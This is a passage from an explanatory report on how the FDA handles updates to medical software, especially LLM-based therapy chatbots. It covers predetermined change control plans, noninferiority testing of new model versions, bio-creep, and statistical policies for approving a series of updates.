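By June 2025 the institute had 58 apps on its list and had removed 11, six of them because the company could not show a benefit, according to Sippli and colleagues. It made those removals because evidence was missing, not because companies had failed to declare changes.

The change rule relies on the company to judge whether an edit could affect the benefit, usually before anyone has tested the edit on patients. That is reasonable when a clinician rewrites lesson 12, since the company knows which words changed and can ask an expert about them. The rule would work poorly for the depression chatbot, because the app company can't report a change in the model developer's infrastructure that it never learned about, and even when it knows of a new model, it has no list of the replies that will differ.

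In the United States, a company can ask the FDA to authorize a plan for future changes along with the device. The FDA database lists no such plan for Rejoyn or for Sleepio, an insomnia app cleared in 2024.

### Why Pear failed and Woebot closed its app

Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, though no new trial had shown that its products didn't work. Its chief executive, Corey McCann, blamed insurers for refusing to pay for them. Other companies bought reSET and Somryst.

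Payment and efficacy are partly linked, because insurers often cite weak evidence when they refuse to pay. Aetna's coverage policy *Prescription Digital Therapeutics* classifies a list of prescription apps, including the diabetes app BlueStar Rx, as unproven because the published evidence is insufficient. FDA authorization did not oblige American insurers to pay. In Germany, insurers must pay for listed apps. Doctors there had written more than a million prescriptions by the end of 2024, and the average prescription that year cost €541.

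Woebot Health closed its app in June 2025, a decision its founder, Alison Darcy, attributed largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorization. She also said that AI was advancing faster than regulators could handle. The closure provides little evidence about whether the rules-based Woebot relieved depression.

### Scripted lessons and generated replies

The precedent supports expecting a similar benefit without a new trial if a scripted program keeps the same lessons and only the device changes. That inference gets weaker with every lesson the company rewrites. Anyone can check whether the lessons are the same. Each reSET lesson takes 10 to 20 minutes, so one person could work through both versions in about a week. The company should then check that patients still finish the lessons and that the parts of the treatment outside the software, such as the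 staff and the prizes, are still in place.

Nobody can read all of a chatbot's possible replies this way. Therabot's 106 users sent about 27,600 messages in a single trial, and a new version would answer nearly all of them in different words. Reviewers could sample the replies, but a sample can miss a rare dangerous one, and approving each reply on its own doesn't show that a long conversation helps. As of November 2025, the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices but none for mental health, so it had no closer precedent.

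Some products mix the two. Limbic Care, for example, delivered a fixed course of exercises through conversation. It performed about as well as the workbook, which is weak evidence that the exercises produced most of the benefit. If they did, a company could keep the exercises word for word, use the model only for the conversation around them, and reasonably argue that much of the benefit would remain with a new model. It could not argue the same for safety, because a patient who mentions suicide will do so in the conversation, where the new model writes the reply.

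## How the FDA handles medical software that changes after authorization

A company can make some changes to its medical software without applying to the FDA, but must apply before making others. It can also ask in advance for permission to make changes it expects to make. These rules cover the depression chatbot only if it is a medical device, which depends largely on what the app company claims for it.

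### When software is a medical device

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. The FDA infers that intention from the company's statements, the product's design and the way the company sells it, according to the agency's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), written for its advisers. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is exempt. If the app company advertises its chatbot as a treatment for depression, the chatbot is a device, but the same model with the same system prompt may not be one if the company advertises it as companionship for stressful days. The FDA would then have no authority over its updates. Most mental health apps on the market are wellness products that the agency has never reviewed.

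The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk devices, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day". Because the agency treats a product's design as evidence of its intended use, an update could in principle turn a wellness app into a device. If a new model starts producing diagnoses of major depression for users, the company will find it hard to argue that the app is only for wellness.

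### Three routes to market

The lowest-risk devices generally need no review before sale. Other devices reach the market by one of three routes.

| Route | Which devices | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Low to moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, called the predicate |
| De Novo classification | Low to moderate risk, with no predicate | The FDA's general rules, plus any it writes for this type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
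| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence |

The FDA authorizes many devices without a randomized trial. It accepts several kinds of scientific evidence, and a 510(k) submission needs performance testing only where the comparison with the predicate device calls for it. The agency is stricter about digital treatments for psychiatric conditions. According to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the FDA's Pamela Scott explained that the rules for existing treatments of this kind require well-controlled clinical trials.

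A therapy chatbot that writes its own replies has no close predecessor, so it would probably need the De Novo route. The FDA can then write requirements for the whole type of device, possibly including terms for later changes. The first company's authorization could therefore determine how its competitors may update their chatbots.

### Which changes need a new submission

The maker of a 510(k) device must submit it to the FDA again before making a major change to its intended use, or any change that "could significantly affect" its safety or effectiveness. The maker of a device with premarket approval must make a submission before any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. The maker first decides whether a change requires a submission, and records changes that don't in its own files.

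The app company can change the depression chatbot's color scheme without a submission to the FDA, but replacing the model almost certainly requires one. An added instruction to keep replies short is harder to classify. The company may in good faith consider it trivial, but it could change the treatment more than new weights would.

These rules suit products that rarely change. In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed letting companies describe future changes to an AI device when they first applied, so that the agency could review the device and the changes together. In December 2022 Congress put these predetermined change control plans, or PCCPs, into law for medical devices in general, not just AI. The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. Baumhardt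 (2025) found in *Small Change* that the final version differed little from the draft, except that it covered AI in general instead of only machine learning. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three main parts (FDA, 2025). Unlike the law, the guidance is not binding.

### What a change plan contains

A plan begins with a description of each change. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the company can test, with a reason for each. A company might plan to retrain its model for better accuracy or to support new cameras. The company also states how often it will release updates, whether people or software will install them, and whether every user will get the same update. The device has to keep its intended use throughout.

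Next comes the modification protocol, which sets out how the company will make and test each change. It has four components:

1. **Data.** The company explains how it will collect new data, who will decide the correct answers, and how it will keep the test cases away from the people developing the model. Developers who can see the test cases may fit the model to them, even without meaning to.
2. **Retraining.** The company identifies which parts of the software may change and what will prompt a change, such as a decline in accuracy.
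3. **Performance tests.** The company fixes its measures, statistical methods and passing scores in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version, since a comparison with only the latest could miss a slow decline.
4. **Update procedure.** The company describes how it will install the update, inform users and watch for problems afterward. The FDA also asks whether it could return users to the previous version.

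The plan ends with an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and then of all the changes together.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an alarm for intensive care patients who are becoming unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without losing more than a set amount of sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects. If a retrained version passes, the maker can release it to hospitals without a new submission. In a variation, the retrained model also predicts instability before it starts. Although this is an improvement, the maker needs a new submission to claim it, because the plan contains no test of prediction.

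The company should tell users on the label that it has a plan for changing the device and that updates may alter how the device performs. After an update, the company should revise the label to describe what changed and how well the current version works. The label should not describe planned changes as if they had already happened.

Releasing a significant change that isn't in the plan, or skipping the plan's tests, generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", even if the company had good intentions. The government can then seize the device or go to court to stop its sale. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different standard for determining the correct answers, so it needs a new submission. Changing the plan itself usually requires one too.

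If the company later submits the device again for another reason, the FDA wants a summary of the changes made under the plan but doesn't intend to review them again. The tests in the plan matter a great deal because the agency doesn't check their results before patients get an update. By law, however, a competitor that uses the device as its predicate must compare its product with the version from before those changes, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version in a new 510(k).

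### A plan for the depression chatbot

Suppose the FDA has authorized the depression chatbot based on a trial, along with a plan for one kind of change. The plan allows the app company to replace the model with a newer pinned version from the same developer and adjust the system prompt to suit it.

| Part of the plan | What the app company commits to |
|---|---|
| Description | At most two replacements a year, for all users; the chatbot remains a treatment for adults with depression |
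| Data | 500 test messages that signal a risk of suicide and 1,500 that don't, classified by three clinicians and hidden from the staff who write prompts |
| Retraining | None by the app company; staff adjust the prompt using separate practice messages |
| Performance tests | How often the chatbot shows a crisis line when it should, and how often it shows one needlessly |
| Update procedure | Notice to patients and prescribers, a new version number on the label, and a way back to the old model while it is available |
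| Impact assessment | Possible benefit: better conversations. Main risks: missed crises and a smaller effect on depression |

The original version shows the crisis line for 480 of the 500 risky messages, or 96%. The company sets a noninferiority margin of 3 percentage points, so a new version passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its difference from the original lies above −3 points. The rate of needless crisis lines also may not rise by more than 2 points.

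The first replacement catches 478 of the 500 messages. It misses 10 that the original caught and catches 8 that the original missed. The difference is −0.4 percentage points, with an interval from −2.1 to 1.3, so it passes that test. It also meets the limit on needless crisis lines, and the company releases it without asking the FDA.

A year later, the company tests a second replacement, which catches 470. It misses 16 messages that the original caught and catches 6 that the original missed. The loss is 2 points, smaller than the 3-point margin, but the interval runs from −3.8 to −0.2. The company can't rule out a loss larger than the margin, so the update fails. This version also shows half as many needless crisis lines, and testers prefer talking to it, but neither advantage can make up for the failed test. Under the FDA's guidance, the company records the failure and doesn't release the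 update.

The company may repeat the test if it finds a cause unrelated to the planned change, such as a faulty test program that cut off long messages. It shouldn't keep rewording the prompt until a version passes. A version that has truly lost exactly 3 points has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tried ten such versions, each on fresh messages, the chance that at least one would pass is about 22%. If it used the same messages every time, the staff would gradually learn what is in the test.

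A 3-point margin is hard to defend for suicide risk because it could allow 300 more missed messages in every 10,000. But a stricter margin needs a bigger test. If the two versions disagree on 4% of messages and the new one is just as good as the old, it has about a 92% chance of passing a 500-message test with a 3-point margin. With a 1-point margin, the company would need about 3,100 messages for an 80% chance.

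Neither test measures whether patients become less depressed. The FDA asks companies to consider whether stored test cases are enough or people need to use the new version. In its ventilator example, the maker checks patients' outcomes. The app company could promise an eight-week trial before every replacement, but then the plan would save it little time.

### When the model developer makes the change

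In all six of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the device maker makes the change. The app company can follow its plan only if it decides when its patients move to a new model. The model developer may take that decision away by retiring the old model or altering it without notice.

Suppose the developer retires the current model soon after the second replacement fails. The company can't release the replacement under its plan or keep the old model. The plan doesn't cover models from other developers, so switching to one would require a new submission. Facchini found that OpenAI gave three months' notice before retiring GPT-4.1. The FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc, an insulin app, after receiving the submission in September 2025, and a novel therapy chatbot might take longer. Even if the FDA reviewed the chatbot as quickly, the company would have about a week to choose a model, test it and write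 the submission. Otherwise it would have to shut off the chatbot while patients were in treatment, which carries its own risks. A better plan would include models from several developers, and the company would test a spare before it needed one.

An unannounced change is harder to fit into the rules. The FDA counts it as a deviation when a company doesn't or can't follow its plan. Read literally, that includes a developer changing the model and patients using the new version before the app company has tested it. There is a case for blaming the company, even if that seems harsh when it didn't know about the change. It chose to depend on a model it doesn't control, and excusing it would leave nobody responsible to patients for the change.

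The FDA's digital health advisers discussed this dependence at their first meeting, in November 2024. According to the FDA, they suggested that companies describe the foundation model in a submission, including its limits and known ways of failing, and share what they can learn about its training data. They considered strong monitoring after sale especially important when little is known about the model. Monitoring is sensible, but it finds a change only after the change has reached patients. Even with weekly test messages, the app company would discover a sudden change three or four days late on average and might miss a small one entirely.

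### The November 2025 meeting on therapy chatbots

The advisers met again on November 6, 2025, to discuss a hypothetical product much like the depression chatbot. It was a prescription chatbot, built on a large language model, for adults with major depression who were not in therapy.

In its paper for the meeting, the FDA argued for sham or active controls because people in behavioral health studies often improve on a placebo. The advisers also thought waiting lists "may not be ideal", according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). The depression chatbot's trial, like Therabot's, used a waiting list, so its 3-point effect might not be enough for authorization even if the product never changed.

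The advisers were more comfortable with a chatbot for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. For a version that would diagnose and treat people without a clinician, they wanted long, high-quality trials run by independent investigators, and suggested that the company might have to show that the chatbot works as well alone as with human involvement. Therabot's trial can't establish this, because staff monitored everyone's messages.

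The FDA suggested that change plans could be particularly useful for generative AI and other software that adapts. It said it would consider how specific the planned changes must be, what limits to place on automatic updates, and how companies would monitor performance and inform users. The paper was for discussion only and didn't propose answers to these questions.

The advisers wanted companies to keep collecting the same kinds of evidence after authorization as before, including how much patients use a chatbot and how their symptoms change. The app company could track symptoms by asking patients to fill in the PHQ-9 every two weeks, though patients who had given up on the chatbot probably wouldn't answer. A sudden worsening after an update would be a useful warning, but without a control group it wouldn't show that the update was the cause. Several advisers also thought information about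 the foundation model could be useful on the label, which would at least let outside researchers know what to test.

One adviser, Dr. Goodman, asked how often a continuously changing system needs revalidation. According to the FDA's summary, Miguel Amador of Complear Health replied that independent organizations should help with the monitoring but did not say how often systems should be checked. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the research group NCHR, thought it nearly impossible to evaluate systems that constantly change, especially with the FDA's limited resources. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen wanted the agency to examine, before authorizing a device, how its model might drift. He also worried that companies would use an authorization to defend themselves against patients seeking redress for harm.

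Two speakers from MIT, Dr. Celi and Mr. Hilel, suggested that the FDA require companies to provide an interface through which independent researchers could test a chatbot with simulated patients. Researchers could then repeat the same tests after a suspected update without waiting for the company to announce one. The tests could reveal that a chatbot had started handling crises differently, although they can't show whether real patients recover.

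### Keeping the language model away from the treatment decision

A company can avoid part of this problem by using a language model for the conversation and ordinary software for the medical decisions. UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, appears to work this way. A clinician enters a patient's insulin plan, including target blood sugar levels and rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by speaking or typing, and a separate program calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules.

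The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025 as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator that patients operated with a keypad. According to UpDoc's summary in the FDA's clearance file (2025), "No clinical testing was performed." The company instead tested the software, its security and whether people could use it safely. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) traces the product to a randomized trial of a voice-based insulin program at Stanford, which ended in 2022. UpDoc didn't publicly describe its use of large language models until 2024, so that trial may have tested quite different conversation software.

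Public documents don't make clear whether the FDA knowingly cleared a language model. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that in June 2026 UpDoc announced what it called the first cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* identifies the product as the diabetes app cleared in December. But in September a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI and none with generative AI. By then the agency was seeking comments on a discussion paper about generative AI devices and had let some into TEMPO, a pilot that waives premarket authorization while companies collect data.

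The clearance file and the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* both describe a "Conversation Service", but neither mentions a language model or generative AI. According to Innolitics, press reports from 2024 said UpDoc used several models, including GPT-4. The most likely explanation is that the FDA reviewed UpDoc as a dose calculator and doesn't count it as a generative AI device, because the conversation software doesn't set the dose. The public documents are consistent with that explanation but don't confirm it. They show that the FDA accepted a conversational interface around a fixed dosing program.

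UpDoc also has a change plan, which allows the company to add new insulin products, offer the app in Spanish or Mandarin, change the layout, adjust certain default settings and import readings from other devices. The dosing program must remain deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. Updated software has to pass every automated test, and imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly. UpDoc can promise perfect scores because each calculation has one right answer, whereas the depression chatbot's plan had to allow some loss in performance.

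Replacing a language model isn't on UpDoc's public list of planned changes. If the company switched models, it would have to decide whether the switch could significantly affect safety, and the switch plausibly could. For example, a patient might say a reading was "one fifty" and the model might record 115. The dosing program would then treat a high reading as normal and might leave the dose too low. The opposite mistake could raise the dose for someone who didn't need more insulin, and too much insulin can be dangerous. UpDoc is supposed to lock and send patients for medical help if they report a symptom that their plan doesn't cover, but that safeguard fails if the model doesn't recognize the symptom.

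These mistakes are much easier to test for than bad therapy. The company could play thousands of recorded statements to a new model and check whether it wrote down the right numbers and symptoms. By the rule of three, 3,000 statements without a mistake would put the upper limit on the error rate at one in 1,000. If 1,000 patients each reported one reading a day, an error rate at that limit would still produce about one wrong entry a day, so the app should also show patients each number and ask them to confirm it.

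The app company could borrow some of this design, for example by using fixed rules to decide when to show a crisis line. But a model would still have to recognize danger in whatever patients wrote. UpDoc uses conversation to collect the information needed for treatment, whereas the depression chatbot's conversation is a large part of the treatment.

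## Testing a new version against the old one, and how small losses accumulate

The tests in the app company's change plan can show whether a new version of the chatbot still recognizes a crisis, but not whether patients still recover. To learn that, the company could run a trial before the old model shuts down, randomly assigning patients to the old or new version. The old version would replace the waiting list as the comparator.

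### Why finding no difference does not show equivalence

A superiority trial tests whether one treatment works better than another. Researchers start from the null hypothesis that the two work equally well, and reject it if their data would be very unlikely under it. But updates often have another purpose. The company may be switching because the new model is cheaper or the developer is retiring the old one. It then mainly wants to know that patients won't lose much, and for that it needs a noninferiority trial. Before the trial, it chooses a margin, which is the largest loss it will tolerate.

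If d is the new version's success rate minus the old one's, and Δ is the margin, the designs differ as follows.

| Design | Null hypothesis | Conclusion if the data rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | d = 0 | One version works better |
| Noninferiority | d ≤ −Δ | The new version is less than Δ worse |
| Equivalence | d ≤ −Δ or d ≥ Δ | The versions are within Δ of each other |

Suppose the company runs a small trial with 50 patients per version, and counts a patient as a success if the PHQ-9 score is lower after eight weeks. The old version succeeds with 40 patients and the new one with 35. The difference of 10 percentage points isn't statistically significant, so the company might announce that it found no difference, even though the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 7. A smaller trial would have been even less likely to find a difference, so treating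 "no significant difference" as a pass would reward the company for testing as few people as possible. Axelsson (2025) warns in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* that researchers are especially prone to present inconclusive results like this one too favorably.

A new version passes a noninferiority test, such as the change plan's crisis-line test, only if the whole interval lies above −Δ. With a 5-point margin, an interval from −4 to −1 points would pass, even though it shows that the new version is worse.

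The two rules can lead to opposite decisions. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a new model that lost slightly more than the tolerated amount on one of 32 groups of test cases. A rule that released the model unless it found significant harm passed it 99.7% of the time, while a noninferiority test passed it 2.6% of the time. The first rule passed it so often partly because it corrected for running 32 tests, which required stronger evidence of harm from each.

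Some release software works more like the first rule. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a check for products that look up documents before replying. With its default settings, it automatically releases a new version if the probability of a loss of more than 3 points is below 50%, and blocks the version outright only if that probability reaches 80%. A version with a 45% chance of an unacceptable loss would therefore be released without human review. By contrast, Sunkavalli required proof of equivalence for updates to the essay graders, and none of the five updates passed.

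### How many people a comparison needs

If the company expects the two versions to be equally good, the number of people it needs per version is approximately:

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / Δ²

p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the two versions. The error rate α is the chance of passing a version that is worse by exactly the margin. The power, 1 − β, is the chance of passing a version that is just as good as the old one. Each z is the matching point on the normal curve.

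Suppose both versions succeed with 80% of patients, and the company chooses a 5-point margin, a one-sided error rate of 2.5% and 90% power. The z values are 1.96 and 1.28, and the square of their sum is about 10.5. The term in brackets is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, and Δ² is 0.0025. The company therefore needs about 1,345 people per version, or 2,690 in all. With a 2-point margin, Δ² falls to 0.0004 and the number rises to about 8,400 per version.

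OpenAI put out three dated releases of GPT-4o in 2024, roughly three months apart. If the company tested a new release every quarter, it would need about 10,800 participants a year with the 5-point margin and 67,000 with the 2-point margin. Therabot's trial, by comparison, had 210. If the developer gives three months' notice before retiring the old model, an eight-week trial leaves about five weeks for recruitment, which means enrolling more than 500 people a week even with the 5-point margin. Trials of this size are feasible in some settings. Penda's clinics enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, but they were already seeing patients every day and measured the outcome after two weeks.

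Comparisons take much less work when the test cases are messages, because both versions can answer the same ones. If the versions make the same decision about a message, neither does better on it, so people only need to judge the messages on which they disagree. If the versions disagree on 2% of messages, the new one can't be more than 2 percentage points worse. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) tested a method based on this idea on 785 pairs of models. It needed a median of 327 human judgments, compared with 2,906 when people judged randomly chosen messages, and it approved 56% of the harmless updates without any human judgments. The method would suit the decision to show a crisis line, but it doesn't cover open-ended replies, which are most of what the chatbot produces.

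Messages from one patient also tend to succeed or fail together, so a thousand messages, ten from each of 100 patients, contain less information than a thousand from different people. If the correlation among a patient's messages is 0.1, the thousand contain about as much information as 526 independent messages. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) adapts noninferiority tests to such clustered data.

### Trials that pass too easily

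Running a trial carelessly can obscure a difference between the versions, which usually hurts the company in a superiority trial but can help it in a noninferiority trial. Suppose 40% of patients in each group stop opening the chatbot within days, and fare the same whichever version they had. A new version that is 5 points worse for the people who keep using it is then only 3 points worse overall. In the trial with 1,345 people per version, this raises the new version's chance of passing from 2.5% to about 24%.

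Patients who switch treatments also make the two groups look more alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants cross over to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly finding noninferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Axelsson describes a common proposal to add a second analysis of only the patients who followed the plan. This avoids the dilution but gives up the protection of randomization. It's reassuring if both analyses agree, but neither can fix a trial in which most patients didn't follow the plan.

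*Through the looking glass* explains that a noninferiority trial also cannot show from its own results that it could have detected a difference. Two useless apps would pass as noninferior to each other. European drug regulators suggest adding a placebo group where that is ethical. For the chatbot, a third group using a sham app would show whether either version was helping, but the trial would need even more participants.

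### How ten small losses add up

In the trial with 1,345 people per version, a new version that is truly 2 points worse than the old one has a 48% chance of passing. If it passes, the next version is compared against it, and that version may also be 2 points worse. After ten updates like this, the success rate would fall from 80% to 60%, even though every version passed a test meant to rule out a loss of 5 points or more.

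Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next generation of trials. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about medical devices such as coronary stents and heart valves, if each generation only has to match the last.

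Assuming ten losses in a row is pessimistic, because about half of the inferior versions would fail the test and the company would have to try about 25 of them to get ten through. Nobody would do that in trials with 2,690 people each, but a team testing versions on stored messages could do it in a few days. If versions 2 points better were as common as versions 2 points worse, the same test would pass more than 99% of the better ones and about half of the worse ones, so the chatbot would improve over time. Creep is most likely when a steady pressure, such as a company's wish to cut its computing costs, tends to make new versions worse.

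The company could prevent the 20-point loss by comparing every new version with the original. A version 6 points worse than the original would then have only about a 0.5% chance of passing. But the model developer may have shut the original down. The company would then have to add up the differences found in successive trials, and the errors in those estimates would accumulate. Even if ten trials of this size each found a difference of exactly zero, the 95% interval for the total change would extend about 9.6 points in either direction.

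*A victim of its own progress* (2026), an article about migraine drugs, recommends basing noninferiority margins partly on the older drug's placebo-controlled trials rather than only on its result in a later comparison. This limits how much of the original benefit can be lost in each comparison. This approach works for migraine because pharmacies can still supply the older drug.

### Approval policies for a series of updates

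*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies what happens when a company approves its own updates by a fixed rule, as the FDA had proposed in a 2019 discussion paper. It considers diagnostic software judged on several measures, such as sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears).

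Under one acceptability rule, a new version must improve on at least one measure and not fall by more than a set margin on any other. If the margin is 5 points, software with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity could change to 77% and 82%. It could not change to 74% and 90%, because sensitivity would fall by 6 points, or to 79% and 79%, because neither measure would improve.

A series of updates that each pass the rule can still make the software worse. Suppose one update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity, and the next gains 1.25 points of sensitivity and loses 2.5 points of specificity. Each is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

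One of the simplest policies requires each new version to be acceptable compared with the original, and another compares it with the version currently in use. Neither limits how many mistakes can build up over many tests, so Feng and colleagues defined two error rates for a whole series of updates.

The first measure is the expected number of bad approvals in a recent window, such as the last 15 rounds. An approval is bad if the new version is an unacceptable replacement for any version approved before it, so the measure also reflects gradual decline.

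The second error rate allows more bad approvals if a company keeps improving its product. It divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks, which are approved versions shown to be better than the previous benchmark on all measures. A matching ratio limits how often the policy wrongly declares a version to be a new benchmark. Feng and colleagues didn't divide by the number of approvals because a company could inflate that number by repeatedly switching between two versions that are each acceptable as a replacement for the other.

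Their policies combine three existing methods to control these rates. Alpha-investing sets a budget of permitted error. Each test uses part of it, and the policy recovers that part once the test falls outside the window. Under the ratio policy, a new benchmark also adds to the budget. Group-sequential testing lets the company check the data several times as they arrive, with thresholds strict enough that the extra checks don't raise the overall error rate. Gate-keeping compares a new version with the oldest approved version first, then with later ones, and stops at the first failure. Because a bad version must pass every comparison to be approved, the policy can run each one at the full error rate instead of dividing the rate among them.

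### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times, with a 5-point margin for both measures. The two simple policies used an error rate of 5% per test, and the two controlled policies allowed a rate of 0.2 over a window of 15 rounds. In the first scenario below, the company proposed versions that traded one measure against the other in the way just described. In the second, versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. In the third, each proposed version scored 4 points higher than the current one on both measures.

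| Policy | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Improvement, then ups and downs: final sensitivity | Large improvements: average sensitivity over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with the current version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Limit the number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
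| Limit the ratio of bad approvals to benchmarks | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Comparing each version with the current one allowed bio-creep in the first scenario. Over about nine approved updates, the software lost 7 points of sensitivity and nearly as much specificity. Comparing with the original prevented this but worked poorly in the second scenario. Once the software had improved well beyond the original, later versions could lose most of the gain and still be approved because they were better than the original. An app company that always tested against its first chatbot would have the same problem.

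The controlled policies avoided both failures. They were slower to approve good updates, so their average sensitivity in the third scenario was about 2 points lower than that of the simple policies. That loss seems modest, although a company with a run of excellent updates would incur it every time. In another scenario, where the company retrained its model on accumulating data, all the policies that allowed updates finished within about a point of one another.

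An allowed rate of 0.2 is fairly lenient, since it permits an average of one bad approval in every five windows of 15 rounds. Feng and colleagues also concluded that their policies could not keep control indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating, and suggested a full expert review every couple of years.

### Where the policies stop working

The guarantees assume that patients and data sources don't change. When Feng and colleagues simulated a ranking of versions that shifted over time, versions that were worse on average sometimes looked better for long enough to be approved. The policy that limited bad approvals ended at 63% sensitivity, compared with 77% for software that was never updated. That gap depends partly on when the simulation stopped, and averaged over the whole run, the policy was about 2 points worse than never updating.

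The policies also need a steady supply of new cases with known answers. Each case can test every version of a diagnostic program, since the old and new software can both read the same scan. But a patient with depression can't go through the same eight weeks twice, once with each chatbot. Feng and colleagues studied only software that informs clinicians, judged by its accuracy, and not software that treats people.

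The controlled policies compare each new version with every version approved earlier. If the product uses a closed language model, the company can't run those comparisons after the developer shuts the old models down. The company could keep every version it had released if it used open-weight models, which is a strong argument for using them in medical products.

### Changing populations and reused test data

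Refusing updates is also risky when the population changes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) used intensive care records from 2009 to 2019 to predict which patients would die in the hospital. Without updates, the model's average error score rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every retrained model would have kept the average at 0.075, but a company can't know in advance that its updates will be that good.

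Feng's solution runs several approval strategies side by side, from refusing every update to approving every update, and gives more weight to those that have done well on recent data. It can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty, which limits the damage when every available model is doing badly. On the hospital data, the method kept the average error near 0.08 and learned to approve updates readily because they were usually improvements. The method's guarantee holds only if the population changes by no more than a known amount from one period to the next. For a diagnostic program, declining could mean asking a doctor. A therapy chatbot that declined to reply to someone in distress would need a clinician ready to take over.

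New test cases are expensive, so companies are tempted to reuse old ones. Four FDA researchers who had discussed the approval policies in an earlier paper (Pennello, Sahiner and colleagues, 2021) joined Feng to study this problem. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), they simulated a developer who tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases and used each result to choose the next change. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. Testing each change at a 10% error rate led to at least one bad approval in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that accuracy had risen by at least 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

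Developers learn less from a test if they are told only whether each version passed, not its score. But even pass-or-fail results can influence later changes in many ways. With 15 updates, there are 32,767 possible combinations of earlier results and next test. The standard correction divides the permitted error equally among them, leaving almost none for any single test. Feng, Pennello and their coauthors carried over unused error from successful tests to later ones and accounted for how similar successive versions were. In a simulation with mostly good updates, the standard correction approved two on average and their best method approved 5.5, while keeping the chance of any bad approval at 10%.

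Using new test cases for every update removes the overfitting, but the chance of passing a bad version by luck still grows with each attempt. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give each successive test a smaller share of a fixed error budget, and the shares shrink fast enough that their total never exceeds the budget. The first test gets about 61% of the budget, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%.

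Sun and colleagues applied this to AI systems that analyze experiments, whose false-positive rate was supposed to stay below 5%. Without checks, updates raised it to as much as 9.8% in one example and 18.3% in the other. The checks kept it at or below 4.5% while preserving most of the systems' ability to detect real effects. They were practical because a computer could generate unlimited test data with known answers. If the depression chatbot's company used the same budget for human trials with a 5-point margin, its tenth trial would need about 3,060 people per version instead of 1,345.

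Many teams use no such safeguards and accept any update that scores higher on their validation data. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found that between 12.5% and 25.6% of such updates to small prediction models brought no improvement on new data. When the apparent gain was half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. Sunaryono's alternative chooses an update using one set of data, tests it on another, and accepts it only if the lower confidence bound on the gain exceeds a minimum. On 12 clinical tasks with past patient data, this method reduced the share of false improvements from 20% to zero.

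### Who should set the margin

A wider margin allows a smaller trial, so the company paying for the trial has a reason to want one. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, the FDA and its European counterpart set the margin for drug trials at the narrower of two limits. The new drug must keep part of the old drug's effect, usually at least half, and any loss must be small enough for clinicians to accept in exchange for the new drug's other advantages.

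For treatments other than drugs, Axelsson describes a similar guideline. Researchers take the lower end of the confidence interval for the standard treatment's effect, ideally from a meta-analysis, and set the margin at no more than half of it. The app company has only its first trial, where the interval ran from 1.6 to 4.4 points on the PHQ-9, so its margin would be 0.8 points. With the same variation in scores, the company would need about 1,180 people per version, nearly eight times as many as in the first trial.

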